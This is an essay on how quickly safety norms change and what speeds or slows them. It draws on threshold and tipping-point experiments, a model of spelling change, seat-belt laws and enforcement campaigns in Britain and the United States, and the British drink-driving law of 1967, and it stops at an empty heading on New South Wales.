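# How quickly norms about technology safety change, and what speeds or slows them

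## Safety norms and how to measure the speed at which they change

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should handle a technology or procedure that can cause harm. Drivers in many countries expect one another to wear seat belts, and surgeons expect their colleagues to wash before operating. Both expectations formed long after cars and operating theatres came into use. Some safety practices (things people or organisations do to lower a technology's risk) became normal within weeks of a law. Others took a generation, and some lapsed after legislators repealed the law behind them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence are now forming their own practices, such as publishing safety policies and letting outsiders examine their models, and the older cases are the main evidence on how quickly such practices become normal.

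### Norms, approval and stigma

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) defines a social norm as a pattern of behaviour that people prefer to follow provided that most others are likely to follow it and believe that others ought to. The definition is drawn from the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. For example, a machinist who wears safety glasses because a metal splinter could blind her is acting on her own judgement, and would wear them if she worked alone. She is following a social norm if she wears them because the people around her do and expect her to.

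The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues called the two halves of that condition descriptive and injunctive norms, which *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* describes as the norm of what is and the norm of what ought to be. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others do, such as that most machinists here wear safety glasses. An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of, such as that the others here think you should wear them. Both are beliefs, so both can be wrong, and people often derive the second from the first. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* suggests that someone who sees more rule-breaking than she expected revises her estimate of how common it is, and then her estimate of how many people mind. A newcomer who sees a row of machinists without glasses concludes that nobody in the shop cares about wearing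 them, even if half the machinists privately do.

Whether a norm is spreading matters as well as how common it already is. *Changing behaviors may be easier when people see norms changing*, a Stanford News article, describes an experiment by the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Greg Walton in a campus café queue. Some customers read that people "limit how much meat they eat", and others read that people "are starting to limit" it. In the second group, 34% ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% in the first. A practice that a fifth of people follow may therefore attract more newcomers when they know that the share is rising.

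Stigma is the loss of standing that a person suffers for doing something. Both unsafe and safe acts can be stigmatized. In the workshop's early years, the older machinists may think wearing safety glasses is timid and make fun of a colleague who does it. Twenty years later, the same machinists may think a colleague who goes without them is a fool. The penalties are mostly small. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) counts everything from imprisonment to frowns and gossip as social sanctions.

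Conduct, approval of the rule and shame at breaking it can change at different speeds. A foreman who posts a rule and stands at the door can change conduct in a morning. Approval may come before or after conduct changes; opposition to seat-belt laws, for example, fell after they came into force. Shame often takes longest, but indoor smoking is an exception. *From vicious to virtuous*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of an analysis by the economist Karine Nyborg and colleagues, covers smoking bans in Norway, Sweden, the UK and elsewhere. Officials did little to enforce these bans, yet smokers began to expect disapproval and went outside to smoke even when in private homes, where no ban applied. Greece's 2010 ban failed, possibly because Greeks did not expect it to change what others would think of people who smoked indoors. Nyborg and colleagues also stress visibility. Neighbours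 can see who recycles but not who misuses antibiotics, so disapproval can do little to discourage the misuse.

### Three clocks

Since these things move separately, "how long did it take?" has no single answer. Three clocks make one case comparable with another:

- The evidence clock runs from the first good evidence that a practice prevents harm to the point where most of the people it concerns follow it.
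- The rule clock runs from the date a binding rule takes effect to that same point.
- The repeal clock starts when the rule or its enforcement ends, and shows whether most people keep up the practice without it.

Suppose a company doctor shows in 1950 that safety glasses prevent most of the workshop's eye injuries. The owner makes them compulsory in 1965, and by 1966 most machinists wear them. The change took sixteen years measured from the evidence, but one year measured from the rule. Someone arguing for compulsion will cite the one year, and someone arguing that institutions are slow will cite the sixteen. If the owner drops the rule in 1980 and the machinists have stopped wearing the glasses by 1981, no norm had formed, and they had worn them only because the foreman enforced the rule.

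Each clock has its own problem. Evidence seldom arrives all at once, and the people who need to act on it may dispute it for years. The rule clock overstates the effect of laws, because legislators tend to act when opinion has already begun to move. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* observes that top-down interventions that trigger norm change are themselves products of shifting attitudes and growing social pressure. A rule clock of one year may therefore mean that the law was powerful, or that the public was ready for it. The repeal clock gives the clearest evidence of a norm, but it can rarely be used, because most safety rules are not repealed. Nyborg and colleagues predict that indoor smoking would stay taboo if governments lifted the bans, but this has not yet been tested.

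All three measures of speed count conduct, which observers can record more easily than shame. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state exactly, as in a law, from implicit norms, which people follow without being able to put them into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. Explicit norms have a date of adoption, but implicit ones usually don't, so historians have to infer when they arose from surveys or from what people did when nobody was checking.

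### Thresholds and tipping points

Ignorance could explain why a workshop would go without safety glasses for sixteen years after the evidence was in, but a group can also keep a norm that nearly everyone in it would like to change. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) explained this with thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. Granovetter adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who also wrote about ice hockey players' reluctance to wear helmets. In Granovetter's example of a riot, "instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, cautious citizens may wait for 80% or 90% of the crowd, and he gave those who would never join a threshold of 100%.

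His example of a hundred-person crowd works just as well with machinists deciding whether to wear safety glasses. One machinist has a threshold of 0, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The machinist at 0 puts on glasses whatever the others do. The machinist at 1 then follows, which makes two wearers, so the machinist at 2 follows, and so on until all hundred wear them. If the machinist with a threshold of 1 is replaced by another with a threshold of 2, the first machinist still puts on glasses, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two wearers. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of people wearing glasses has dropped from a hundred to one.

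According to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), a cascade in general reaches everyone only if, at every level of participation L from zero to one below the size of the group, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. In the altered crowd, this condition fails at L = 1 because only one person has a threshold that low. In a group where everyone has a threshold of 1, it fails at L = 0. Nobody would act first, even though the members are on average far more willing to act than those of Granovetter's first crowd. Surveys of average attitudes are therefore poor predictors of when behavior will change.

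In Granovetter's model, each machinist acts exactly when the number of others acting reaches his threshold. Real people are less exact, which makes the outcome more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the exact rule with a probability of acting, so that someone close to her threshold might join a little too soon or too late. With an average error rate of about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because an occasional early act kept the cascade going where it would otherwise have stopped. In larger groups, someone could start a cascade by chance even if no one's threshold was low enough to act first. A workshop where one stubborn person blocks a hundred is therefore an extreme case, though a cascade can still stall when too few people act early.

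A tipping point is the share of adopters beyond which adoption spreads to a majority on its own. For decades researchers had only rough estimates of it. Simulations had put it as low as 10% of a population, and observers of women's entry into corporate leadership had suggested 30% or 40%. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured it by letting small groups establish a convention and then trying to overturn it. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired members at random and showed both partners a picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's choice and did not know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on one name.

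The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. They ran the groups in five pairs, with a committed minority below 25% in one group of each pair and at or above 25% in the other. In all five groups below 25%, the old name remained in use, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new one. In all five groups at or above 25%, a majority came to use the new name. Where the minority was 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the other players switched. In one pair, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

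The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded 25%, so the tipping point in this game lies somewhere between. Centola and colleagues warn that it isn't the same everywhere. In their model, it rises the longer people remember past encounters, but stays well under half. The game also leaves out most of what makes a safety practice hard to adopt. Players had no attachment to the made-up names they gave strangers' faces, and switching names caused no physical discomfort or lost output. The researchers also supplied the committed minority, while a workshop has to find about a quarter of its people who are willing to be mocked for adopting the practice.

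Andreoni and colleagues studied that difficulty in a laboratory experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. They put 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego into 54 groups, most of them of 20 people. In each period every player met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. A player whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group choosing that colour, so the first to deviate paid the most. Then the experimenters switched the players' preferences one by one until everyone earned more from green. All the players knew that this was happening and roughly how fast, so misjudging the others' preferences could not explain why a group stayed with blue.

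Their model puts the tipping point at

0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p)

where b is the extra reward for choosing the colour one prefers and p is the largest penalty for failing to match. If the reward is 14% of the penalty, 43% of the group must move before the rest have reason to follow. If it is 40% of the penalty, 30% will do. A player who believes that her own move will bring the change forward has a lower personal threshold, which comes from multiplying b/p by one plus the number of rounds she thinks she will save. To go first in the 43% case she would have to believe that she was saving about six rounds. In the 30% case one and a half would be enough, and the players' behaviour implied an average belief of about 1.7. A modest change in rewards can thus turn a group with almost no willing instigators into one with plenty.

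| What Andreoni and colleagues varied | Tipping point | Groups that left blue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher reward for the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
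| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Bonus for the four who had backed the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline groups, the share choosing green never passed 20%, even when nearly everybody would have gained from the change, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, an economics site. Players who could set the penalty themselves did little better, and only one of their six groups left blue. Those who still preferred blue set the penalty high, and some who preferred green then raised it too, to avoid the losses of a messy transition. These players were punishing a change they wanted their group to make, which is the closest laboratory parallel to stigma on the safe act.

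When the tipping point was left unchanged, the remedies that worked best let players know what the others wanted. With a poll or a public announcement, nine of twelve groups abandoned the old norm according to the working paper, or ten according to the VoxEU summary. Instant feedback led pioneers to make fewer attempts, because they saw immediately how few others had joined them. Paying pioneers produced more of them in every group but tipped only half the groups, since the bonus did not motivate the slightly more cautious people who had to switch next. Most instigators earned less than they would have if everybody had stayed with blue. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the table's first four rows, and it also fits all ten of Centola and colleagues' groups. Still, the sessions lasted under 75 minutes and the stakes averaged $36, so the percentages apply only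 to the game. The lesson about expectations probably applies more widely, because it depends on people waiting for one another, which they also do in workshops.

Strong pressure to conform also changes the shape of the adoption curve. De, Nau and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures*, modelled populations whose members weigh their own benefit against fitting in with the majority. The more conformist populations resisted a better norm for longer. But where the line between keeping and breaking the norm was sharp, they switched faster than the individualist ones once the new norm had a majority. A practice whose adoption has stayed flat for years may therefore still spread quickly later. The time taken to reach 50% adoption does not show whether a practice spread steadily or stayed rare for years first.

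### How hard an institution pulls

Thresholds explain why groups get stuck, but not how many years a norm takes to change. Measuring that requires a large number of dated changes, which researchers have for spelling but not for safety. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) traces 2,541 changes of spelling and wording in English and Spanish through about five million digitised texts from 1800 to 2008. Some followed a ruling by a formal institution, the Royal Spanish Academy, which changed *quando* ("when") to *cuando* in 1815. Others followed an informal authority, as when American dictionaries preferred *center* to *centre*. In a third group, one form gained on the other without any authority taking sides.

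One equation covers all of them. For a change that an institution backs and some writers resist, it reads

n(t + 1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ) n(t) + (1 − c) γ E

The symbols have these meanings:

- n(t) is the share of uses in year t that take the new form.
- c is the probability that a writer is committed to one form and ignores all influence. Here the committed writers hold to the old form; where they favour the new one, c is added to the right-hand side.
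- γ (gamma) is the probability that an uncommitted writer follows the institution. Otherwise the writer copies whichever form turns up, in proportion to how common it already is. Gamma is in effect the institution's yearly pull.
- E is the institution's support for the new form: 1 if it promotes that form, and ½ if it is neutral.

The fitted values were γ = 0.2 and c = 0.006 for the Spanish reforms, and γ = 0.02 and c = 0.003 for the American spellings. In the two largest sets of changes without an authority, γ was practically zero, and a small core of writers committed to the new form drove the change. The *-ra* form of the Spanish past subjunctive, one of two forms, rose this way from about 20% of uses to about 80% over two centuries.

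A tenfold difference in pull makes more than a tenfold difference in time. Start both cases at 50% adoption. After one year the academy's spelling stands at about 60%, and the dictionaries' spelling at just under 51%. Repeating the step, the academy's form reaches 80% after 4.4 years and the dictionaries' form after 72. Holdouts account for part of the gap. Without them the times would be 4.1 and 45 years, so they add a few months under the academy and 27 years under the dictionaries. The reason is that the new form can never climb above a ceiling of roughly γ / (γ + c), which is 97% in the first case and 87% in the second. When the pull is weak, a tiny stubborn minority holds back the whole curve. (Many of the holdouts in the Spanish data are reprints and historical works, not defiant authors.)

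The academy's reforms took about the same time in 1815, when the sample held 59 books, as in 1954, when it held 2,774. The informal figure of 72 years is harder to interpret. Amato and colleagues started counting in the year each American form overtook its British rival, so the figure excludes the time the American form took to reach half of all uses. Those starting years are also spread across two centuries. *Behavior* overtook *behaviour* almost a century before *behaviors* overtook *behaviours*. The data also include only changes that did happen, and a list of safety practices that eventually succeeded has the same bias.

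Spelling is an imperfect guide to safety for a more basic reason: a writer loses nothing by changing it. *Cuando* is as easy to write as *quando*, and no printer loses customers by adopting it. But safety glasses fog and pinch, and a company that reports its own faults may lose sales to one that keeps quiet. The same rule should have less influence when following it has such drawbacks, unless somebody enforces it or the danger is plain enough to outweigh them. Records of spelling are also more trustworthy because the printed word is itself the behavior being measured, whereas a signed log of glasses issued does not show that anyone wore them.

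The difference matters most when measuring how quickly a norm fades after its rule is repealed. Suppose the academy withdrew its ruling once *cuando* had reached 97%. With γ at zero and the same few holdouts, the equation predicts that the new spelling would take about 110 years to fall to 50%, because writers would keep copying what they saw and have no reason to return to the old form. By contrast, a machinist whose safety glasses fog has a reason to take them off on the first day the foreman stops checking.

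## Seat belts: what a law and visible enforcement did

A seat belt is much like the machinist's safety glasses. It is slightly uncomfortable, it makes no difference on almost every journey, and other people can see whether someone is wearing it. For decades, governments have sent observers to the roadside to count belt use, so this change is easier to date than most. In Britain, a law raised belt use from half of drivers to nearly all within weeks. The first American state law took effect at almost the same time, but the United States took more than thirty years to reach 90%.

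### The British law of 1983

In January 1962 the consumer magazine *Which?* urged its readers to wear seat belts and published a first British survey, which found that belts cut the likelihood of death and serious injury by 60%, according to *Seat Belts*, a chronology by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents. From 1967 new cars had to have belts in the front. In the 1970s, television commercials with the slogan "Clunk Click" showed what happened to people who went through the windscreen. Persuasion brought belt use to between 30% and 40%, where it levelled off.

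Members of Parliament and peers tried and failed thirteen times to make wearing seat belts compulsory, according to PACTS, a parliamentary road-safety council that grew out of the campaign. Many of the bills failed for reasons unrelated to their merits. One had a majority of 110 at its second reading in the 1976–77 session but failed because too few members were in the House. The Lords defeated another by 55 votes to 53, general elections ended two more attempts, and in 1980 members kept debating a bill until its time ran out. In 1981 Lord Nugent of Guildford, RoSPA's president, attached a seat-belt amendment to a transport bill. The Conservative government and the Labour front bench both opposed it, but the Commons passed it on 28 July for a three-year trial.

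The law took effect on 31 January 1983. That April a transport minister gave the Commons the results of counts at 55 roadside sites (Hansard 1983, the official record of Parliament). In January 50% of drivers were wearing belts. In February 93% were, and in March 95%, though the sample was too small to show that March was really higher than February. The figures for front-seat passengers were almost identical. Persuasion had achieved 30% to 40%, and nearly all of January fell before the law, so the January figure suggests that some drivers had started early.

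The change in seat belt use took about a month from when the law took effect, which is faster than the Spanish academy's new spellings spread. Measured from the *Which?* survey, it took 21 years. There was no repeal to measure from, because both Houses voted overwhelmingly in 1986 to keep the law. In 2009, surveys still found 95% of drivers wearing belts.

### New York's first year

American cars had seat belts almost as early as British ones. The federal government required them in new cars from 1968, but a 1982 survey of 19 cities found only about 11% of front-seat occupants wearing them, according to Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts's Seat Belt Law*. Voluntary use may have fallen over the preceding decade. In a 1973 Gallup poll, 28% of adults said they had worn a belt the last time they rode in a car, but only 17% said so in 1982, according to the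 Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Most people who didn't wear belts still believed they worked. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a study for carmakers, reported in 1985, in which 86% of Americans believed belts saved lives but only 41% used them.

New York was the first state to require adults in general to wear seat belts. Its law took effect on 1 December 1984, and police gave warnings for a month before writing tickets. The maximum fine was $50, with no penalty points. *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law* (Rood, Kraichy and McCartt, 1987) covers the law's first year, using three roadside surveys of more than 200,000 people each and three telephone surveys of about a thousand drivers each.

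| Measure in New York | October 1984, before the law | March–April 1985 | September 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-seat occupants seen wearing belts | 16% | 57% | 46% |
| Drivers in favour of the law | 64% | 65% | 71% |
| Drivers who expected strict enforcement (1984) or thought it strict (1985) | 40% | 27% | 23% |
| Regular wearers who gave the law as their reason | 5% | 50% | 36% |
| Regular wearers who gave safety as their reason | 66% | 39% | 52% |

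Seat belt use had probably been higher before April. In January 1985, just after ticketing began, a smaller count in four metropolitan areas found higher use than in April in three of them. Around Albany, use had jumped from 18% to about 75%. Rood and colleagues estimate that, even with the later decline, 220 fewer people died in 1985 than would have without the law, a reduction of 18%.

Belt use and support for the law changed almost independently. In the law's first months, use rose by 41 percentage points and support by one. Over the following summer, support rose by six points while use fell by eleven. The two also diverged by region. In September, New York City had the highest support (78%) and the lowest use (40%), while the upstate counties had the lowest support (65%) and the highest use (53%). A pollster who measured only support would have ranked the regions in the wrong order for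 belt use and concluded in September that the norm was getting stronger.

Still, drivers were developing a motive besides fear of a ticket. In March, half of those who said they wore a belt always or most of the time gave the law as their reason. By September more of them gave safety. People who stopped wearing belts cannot account for the whole shift, because the number giving safety as the reason rose from about 326 to about 425 in samples of roughly the same size. DePianto (2014), in *Sticky Compliance*, models how this could happen using the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one has it. People who obey a burdensome rule also gain benefits, such as a lower risk of injury, and then value those benefits more than before. The drivers' own accounts call for some caution, however, because 84% told interviewers in March that they always or mostly wore a belt, while observers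 in April counted 57% wearing one.

Rood and colleagues attribute the decline in belt use to a fading fear of being caught. Police kept enforcing the law throughout 1985, when courts recorded just over 30,000 convictions, about three for every thousand licensed drivers, spread fairly evenly over the year. But drivers had expected stricter policing than they saw, and the state had deliberately promoted the benefits of belts instead of tough enforcement. New York City doesn't fit this explanation well. The share of its drivers who thought enforcement was strict rose slightly between March and September, from 22% to 24%, yet belt use there fell by 16 points, more than anywhere else in the state.

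### Primary and secondary enforcement

Other states soon followed New York, and by 1996 every state except New Hampshire required belts in the front seat. New York's law allowed primary enforcement, which means police may stop a car solely because someone in it is not wearing a belt. Many of the new laws were weaker and allowed only secondary enforcement, which means police may write a ticket for the belt only after stopping the car for something else, such as speeding or an expired licence tag. A driver under a secondary law who obeys the other traffic rules can leave the belt off at almost no risk of a fine.

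The value of the stronger power depends on how many people already wear belts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, estimated this from 27 states that moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Rounded, the equation in IIHS's *Seat belt law calculator background and methodology* is

u* = 0.314 + 0.736u − 0.051u²

where u is the share wearing belts before the change and u* the share afterwards. A state at 50% would rise to about 67%, a gain of 17 points. A state at 90% would rise to about 94%, because few people remain to be won over. Early studies of such changes found gains of about 14 points, and more recent ones find less.

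The national figures for 2025 agree with the equation's upper end. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports that 91.9% of front-seat occupants wore belts in the District of Columbia and the 35 states with primary laws, compared with 88.7% in the other states. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (89.4% to 93.9% and 85.7% to 91.2%, respectively), and the two groups of states may differ in ways besides their belt laws. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) also associates primary laws with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Its estimates for secondary laws are smaller and change with the statistical model.

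### Checkpoints and publicity

A power to stop cars does little if drivers never see police use it. North Carolina's first years under its belt law were much like New York's. Belt use rose from about 25% to 45% while police gave only warnings, reached 78% when they began to fine people, and then fell to about 64%. In October and November 1993 the state tried visible enforcement. Like random breath testing for alcohol, this relies on people seeing and hearing about the policing, so that they expect to be caught. The campaign, Click It or Ticket, followed a Canadian model that combined intensive policing with publicity about it. The state repeated the campaign in July 1994, and over the two waves police held 6,364 checkpoints and issued 58,883 citations for unworn belts.

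Williams, Reinfurt and Wells (1996), in *Increasing seat belt use in North Carolina*, found that drivers' belt use rose from 64% before the campaign to 80% in November 1993, fell to 73% by May 1994, and was back at 81% in August after the second wave. Because use rose with each wave and fell in between, some other change in the state is unlikely to explain the rises. From the trend in casualties, they estimate that the programme prevented 45 deaths and 320 serious injuries in the following six months. More than 85% of the people they polled by telephone favoured such programmes, so thousands of checkpoints had not turned the public against belts.

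The campaign combined policing with publicity, so its results could not be used to measure the effect of each. A later campaign came closer to separating the two. In May 2001 eight southeastern states with more than fifty million inhabitants ran Click It or Ticket together in weekly stages. *Evaluation of NHTSA's Region IV Click It or Ticket Campaign, May 2001* (Solomon, 2002) reports that belt use rose from 65% to 67% after a week of news coverage and was still 67% after a week of paid advertisements announcing the coming enforcement. Police then issued 119,805 belt citations during two weeks of intensive enforcement, and use rose to 74%. Advance publicity alone therefore accounted for two of the nine points. In Tennessee use rose from 53% to 73%, although its police had only secondary powers.

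It is less clear why the checkpoints worked. The share of drivers who had recently heard about belt enforcement rose from 37% to 63%, but the share who thought they would always be likely to get a ticket for not wearing a belt rose only from 27% to 30%. Perhaps the checkpoints worked partly by reminding people of the rule or convincing them that the authorities were serious about it, and not only by making them expect a fine.

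The gains can disappear within months if enforcement is not repeated. South Carolina's own campaign in November 2000 raised belt use from 65% to 79%, but six months later, at the baseline for the regional campaign, use was back to 65%. North Carolina, after more than seven years of repeated efforts, started the same regional campaign at 80%. Solomon has no figures for a state that built up high use and then stopped enforcing, so North Carolina's level may reflect habit, continued enforcement or both. Observers measure national belt use in early June, immediately after the annual Click It or Ticket campaign, so the 91.3% that NHTSA reports for 2025 may be somewhat above the average for the year.

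### Two backlashes

In the early 1970s federal regulators required 1974 models to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Belt use was higher in these cars than in cars with reminders or no device, according to Marist Poll, but many drivers resented being controlled, and Congress quickly restricted both interlocks and long warning buzzers. NHTSA has attributed the opposition partly to how few Americans wore belts at the time, only 11% to 14%.

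Half a century later, with nine in ten people wearing belts, persistent reminders are returning without a new legal requirement. Federal rules still required a reminder of only 4 to 8 seconds in March 2026, according to IIHS (2026). But in 2022 the institute began rating how well each model's reminders work, and manufacturers improved them to earn better ratings. Only 16% of the 2022 models it evaluated earned a good rating, compared with about 71% of the 2025 models.

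The other backlash ended a state law. From 1 January 1986, police in Massachusetts could fine people $15 for not wearing a belt, but only if they had stopped them for another reason. Jerry Williams, a Boston radio host, campaigned against the law on his afternoon programme from the first day. He told a newspaper that he and his allies wore belts but did not want the state to force them to. Volunteers collected about 44,000 valid signatures for a referendum, which required about 31,000. Supporters of the law spent as much as $400,000 on advertising and publicity, but 53% of voters chose to repeal it that November.

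Rood and colleagues suggest that New York's leniency in the law's first year may have spared it this kind of revolt. Massachusetts had a smaller fine and a weaker power to impose it, but still had a revolt. Leniency may even have contributed, because fewer than 40% of the state's residents wore belts, so most voters were asked to retain a law they were breaking.

Massachusetts went seven years without a belt law after the repeal. In November 1993 about 32% of people there wore belts, compared with 62% nationally. Use had not collapsed, but it had not risen far under the law either, so the case is weak evidence about whether a well-established habit would survive repeal. States that repealed their motorcycle helmet laws provide a better test. The Massachusetts legislature passed a new belt law over the governor's veto in February 1994, again with secondary enforcement. Opponents forced another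 referendum, and this time 59.5% voted to keep the law. Mental Floss reports that belt use in the state was almost 82% in 2018, still about eight points below the national rate.

### Opposition before and after a rule

The second Massachusetts vote and New York's rising support both suggest that people object less to a rule once they have lived with it. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) tested this idea more generally in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (reactance is resistance to a loss of personal freedom). They first analysed 2005 and 2006 surveys of 49,674 people in 26 European countries about bans on smoking in indoor workplaces. Three countries introduced bans between the two surveys. Average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium, according to Faunalytics' summary of the paper, *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic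 Policy Change*. It did not fall significantly in Spain, where the ban was only partial. The Technical University of Munich's press release, *Why people reject new rules* (2025), also mentions surveys on American seat-belt laws but gives no figures for them.

In six experiments that followed, 4,629 people in Britain and Germany read about a policy, such as a 30% tax increase on cars, compulsory vaccination, a motorway speed limit or a ban on commuting by car. Half read that it would begin in a year and half that it had begun a year ago, and all rated how angry they were with the government. Resistance was 16% lower on average among those who read that the policy was already in force. People who imagined a future ban thought more about what they would personally lose. Writing about such losses increased participants' resistance, and reading about the benefits to society reduced it.

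The participants in these experiments had not paid the tax or left the car at home themselves. Someone who reads that a ban began a year ago may infer that it turned out to be tolerable, or that protest is now pointless. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025) also notes that the studies did not take account of people's general trust in government. Evidence from real belt laws only partly supports the idea. In New York, opposition was 25% before the law and still 25% three months after police began ticketing. It fell to 19% only by September, when many people had stopped complying and most drivers did not think enforcement was strict, so opposition may have fallen partly because the law required little of them in practice. In the eight southeastern states, the share of people who said police should enforce the belt law strictly rose slightly,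 from 74% to 79%, during the weeks when police were doing so. But opposition does not always fade soon enough to save a law, since Massachusetts voters repealed theirs after ten months.

### Why one country took weeks and the other decades

The American kind of law worked about as well in its first weeks as the British one. Seat belt use rose by 43 percentage points in Britain between January and February 1983, and by about 57 in the Albany area between October 1984 and January 1985. The two countries differed in how many people wore seat belts before the law, what happened after the first weeks, and how many legislatures had to act.

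Belt use among British drivers rose from about 50% to 95%, which made anyone without a belt conspicuous. In New York it rose from 16% to only 57% of people in front seats at the spring count, so someone who stopped wearing a belt didn't stand out. Use then fell, even though 57% is well above any of the tipping points that Centola and Andreoni and their colleagues measured. Players in those games lost something when others chose differently, but a driver loses nothing when the driver in the next lane does. The penalty for not wearing a belt therefore had to come from the police or from other people's disapproval. New York's policing was light, and disapproval had probably had little time to form after a few months.

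Britain had also prepared for longer than New York. Parliament had debated seat belts for most of a decade, and the requirement took effect eighteen months after the vote, compared with about six months in New York. It is impossible to tell from the British figures how much this preparation, fear of the police and simple obedience to a new law each contributed to the jump, because all three affected the whole country at once.

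Seat belt use rose slowly across the United States largely because states started at different times. One vote in the House of Commons covered all of Great Britain, but it took twelve years after the first US state law for all but one of the states to have one. Many states then waited years longer to let police stop a car solely because someone wasn't wearing a belt. National use among drivers rose from 11% in 1980 to 49% in 1990, and use among front-seat occupants reached 90% in 2016.

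According to NHTSA, fewer than 9% of American front-seat occupants went without belts in daytime in 2024, but they made up 39.7% of the front-seat occupants who died in daytime crashes. Belts roughly halve the risk of death, which explains only part of that difference. The people who still refuse to wear them are probably also in more crashes, or worse ones. Belt use rose faster at first in Britain, but PACTS found that 31% of the people who died in vehicles there in 2018 were not wearing a belt.

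## Drink-driving: how a common habit became shameful

A person who refuses to wear a seat belt mainly endangers himself, but a drunk driver may kill a stranger. Other people therefore have more reason to condemn drink-driving, and today most of them do. In the 1960s and 1970s, many drivers considered it an ordinary part of an evening out. Britain's breath-test law of 1967 reduced drink-driving for a few years, but drivers took much longer to become ashamed of it.

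### When being caught was bad luck

The British government's first drink-driving film, in 1964, showed an office Christmas party and gave viewers a polite reminder about driving home, according to the Department for Transport's *92% of people feel ashamed to drink and drive*. In The Independent's *Drink-driving 2014 Christmas campaign*, a former patrol officer recalls that drivers caught before Christmas showed no shame and thought they had been unlucky, as if in a lottery.

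*How thirty years of drink drive communications saved almost 2,000 lives* (Bullmore and Watkins, 2012) collects the results of regular surveys of British drivers, which began in 1979. In the first survey, 55% of young male drivers agreed that it was just bad luck if someone was caught. About 61% of all male drivers said it was difficult to have any social life without some drinking and driving. Roughly half of male drivers and 60% of young ones reported driving after drinking, though some of them had drunk too little to break the law. In 1980–81, 15% of male drivers and 21% of young ones had driven after six or more units of alcohol, or about three pints of beer.

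### The breath test of 1967

The Road Safety Act 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Until then, prosecutors had to persuade a court that drink had impaired the driver, and juries often sympathised with the accused. The government had wanted police to test drivers at random but dropped the idea after protests about civil liberties, so police could demand a breath test only after an accident or a moving traffic offence, or if they suspected the driver had been drinking. The main penalty, a year's loss of licence, had been in place since 1962, so the Act made conviction more likely without making the punishment much harsher.

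The American sociologist H. Laurence Ross looked for a break in the monthly casualty figures when the measure took effect on 9 October. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66% between September and October, while those during weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking, barely changed. The safety researcher Leonard Evans, in a chapter on his website, Science Serving Society, calls this one of the largest changes ever observed after a traffic-safety measure. Drivers apparently kept drinking but left the car at home when they did. Alcohol sales and distances driven stayed about the same, but the share of drivers who admitted combining drinking and driving fell from 60% in September to 48% in January, and more people walked to the pub.

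The effect lasted only a few years. In 1967, before the Act came into force, 32% of the drivers killed were over the new limit. The share fell to 20% in 1968 but rose to 30% by 1972 and 38% in 1975, although the limit had not changed.

Ross attributed the relapse to drivers learning how rarely police tested anyone. British police carried out about 70,000 breath tests in 1970, fewer than police in Los Angeles County, which had about an eighth of Britain's population. They tested so few drivers that the government had to throw away hundreds of thousands of expired testing kits. Ross thought that lawyers' attacks on the Act had prolonged its effect, because each disputed case put the law back in the news and made the threat seem larger than it was. Officials also blamed rising alcohol consumption, but Ross found the same pattern elsewhere. In 1981 the New Zealand news agency NZPA reported on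 his study of 14 countries, where strict laws and police blitzes had reduced serious casualties for a time but had no long-term effect on deaths.

Britain's relapse into drink-driving suggests what might have happened if the law had been repealed. The law stayed in force, but drivers stopped fearing it, and other people's disapproval was too weak to deter them.

### Random breath testing in New South Wales

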